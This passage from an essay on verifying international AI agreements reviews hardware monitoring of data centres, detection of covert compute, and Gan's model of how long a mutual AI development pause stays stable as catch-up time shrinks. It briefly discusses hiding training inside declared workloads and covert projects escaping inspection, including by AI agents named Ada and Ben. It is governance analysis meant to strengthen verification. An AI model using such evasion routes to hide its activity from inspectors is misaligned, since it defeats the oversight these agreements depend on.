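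Researchers are working on several of the missing devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The owner would keep the data so that trusted computers could later repeat the calculations and compare results. The design does not cover repeating the calculations or searching for hidden communication links. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. The recordings include episodes of training hidden inside work declared as serving users, the kind of cheating an inspector would most need to notice.

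*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as already deployable but points out that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful about AI agreements partly because access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests a problem with this, because inspectors with weaker instruments need to see more, which puts more secrets at risk. These can include commercial secrets as well as military ones. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

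Inspectors also have to know where to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis showing that outsiders can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though smaller ones may be detectable with more effort. Research may need far less equipment than training a large system, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking limits on it, including methods for finding covert projects. If a dangerous agent could run on a few machines, counting large data centres would show only that Ada had not armed on a large scale.

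### Whether there is time to respond

Detection deters Ada only if Ben can still respond. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how to respond to a discovered violation and what would make that response a deterrent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Each could secretly resume, and each pays for monitoring that might catch the other. The pause is sustainable if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement, but racing is also an equilibrium.

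Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project started later would catch up faster. In Gan's example, one country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.7 months. Faster catch-up leaves less time to react, so the countries have to monitor each other more closely. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Gan's test case, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause.

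These dates depend on assumed payoffs, costs and rates of progress, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast how long a real pause would last. Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. Including it would probably shorten the time further, because closer monitoring would also expose more secrets. Evenly matched rivals also have less time in the model. If the lagging country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

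The obstacles to transparency that Clifton names, such as the pressure of a close race, make the timing harder for AI agents. Until Ada and Ben could understand each other's workings, they would have to rely on what they could observe from outside, as the interwar navies did. An outside observer can see much less of software than of a shipyard. If inspection meant running long simulations, Ben might lack the resources for it even if Ada gave him everything he asked for. He would also have to repeat it because Ada would keep changing as she learned.
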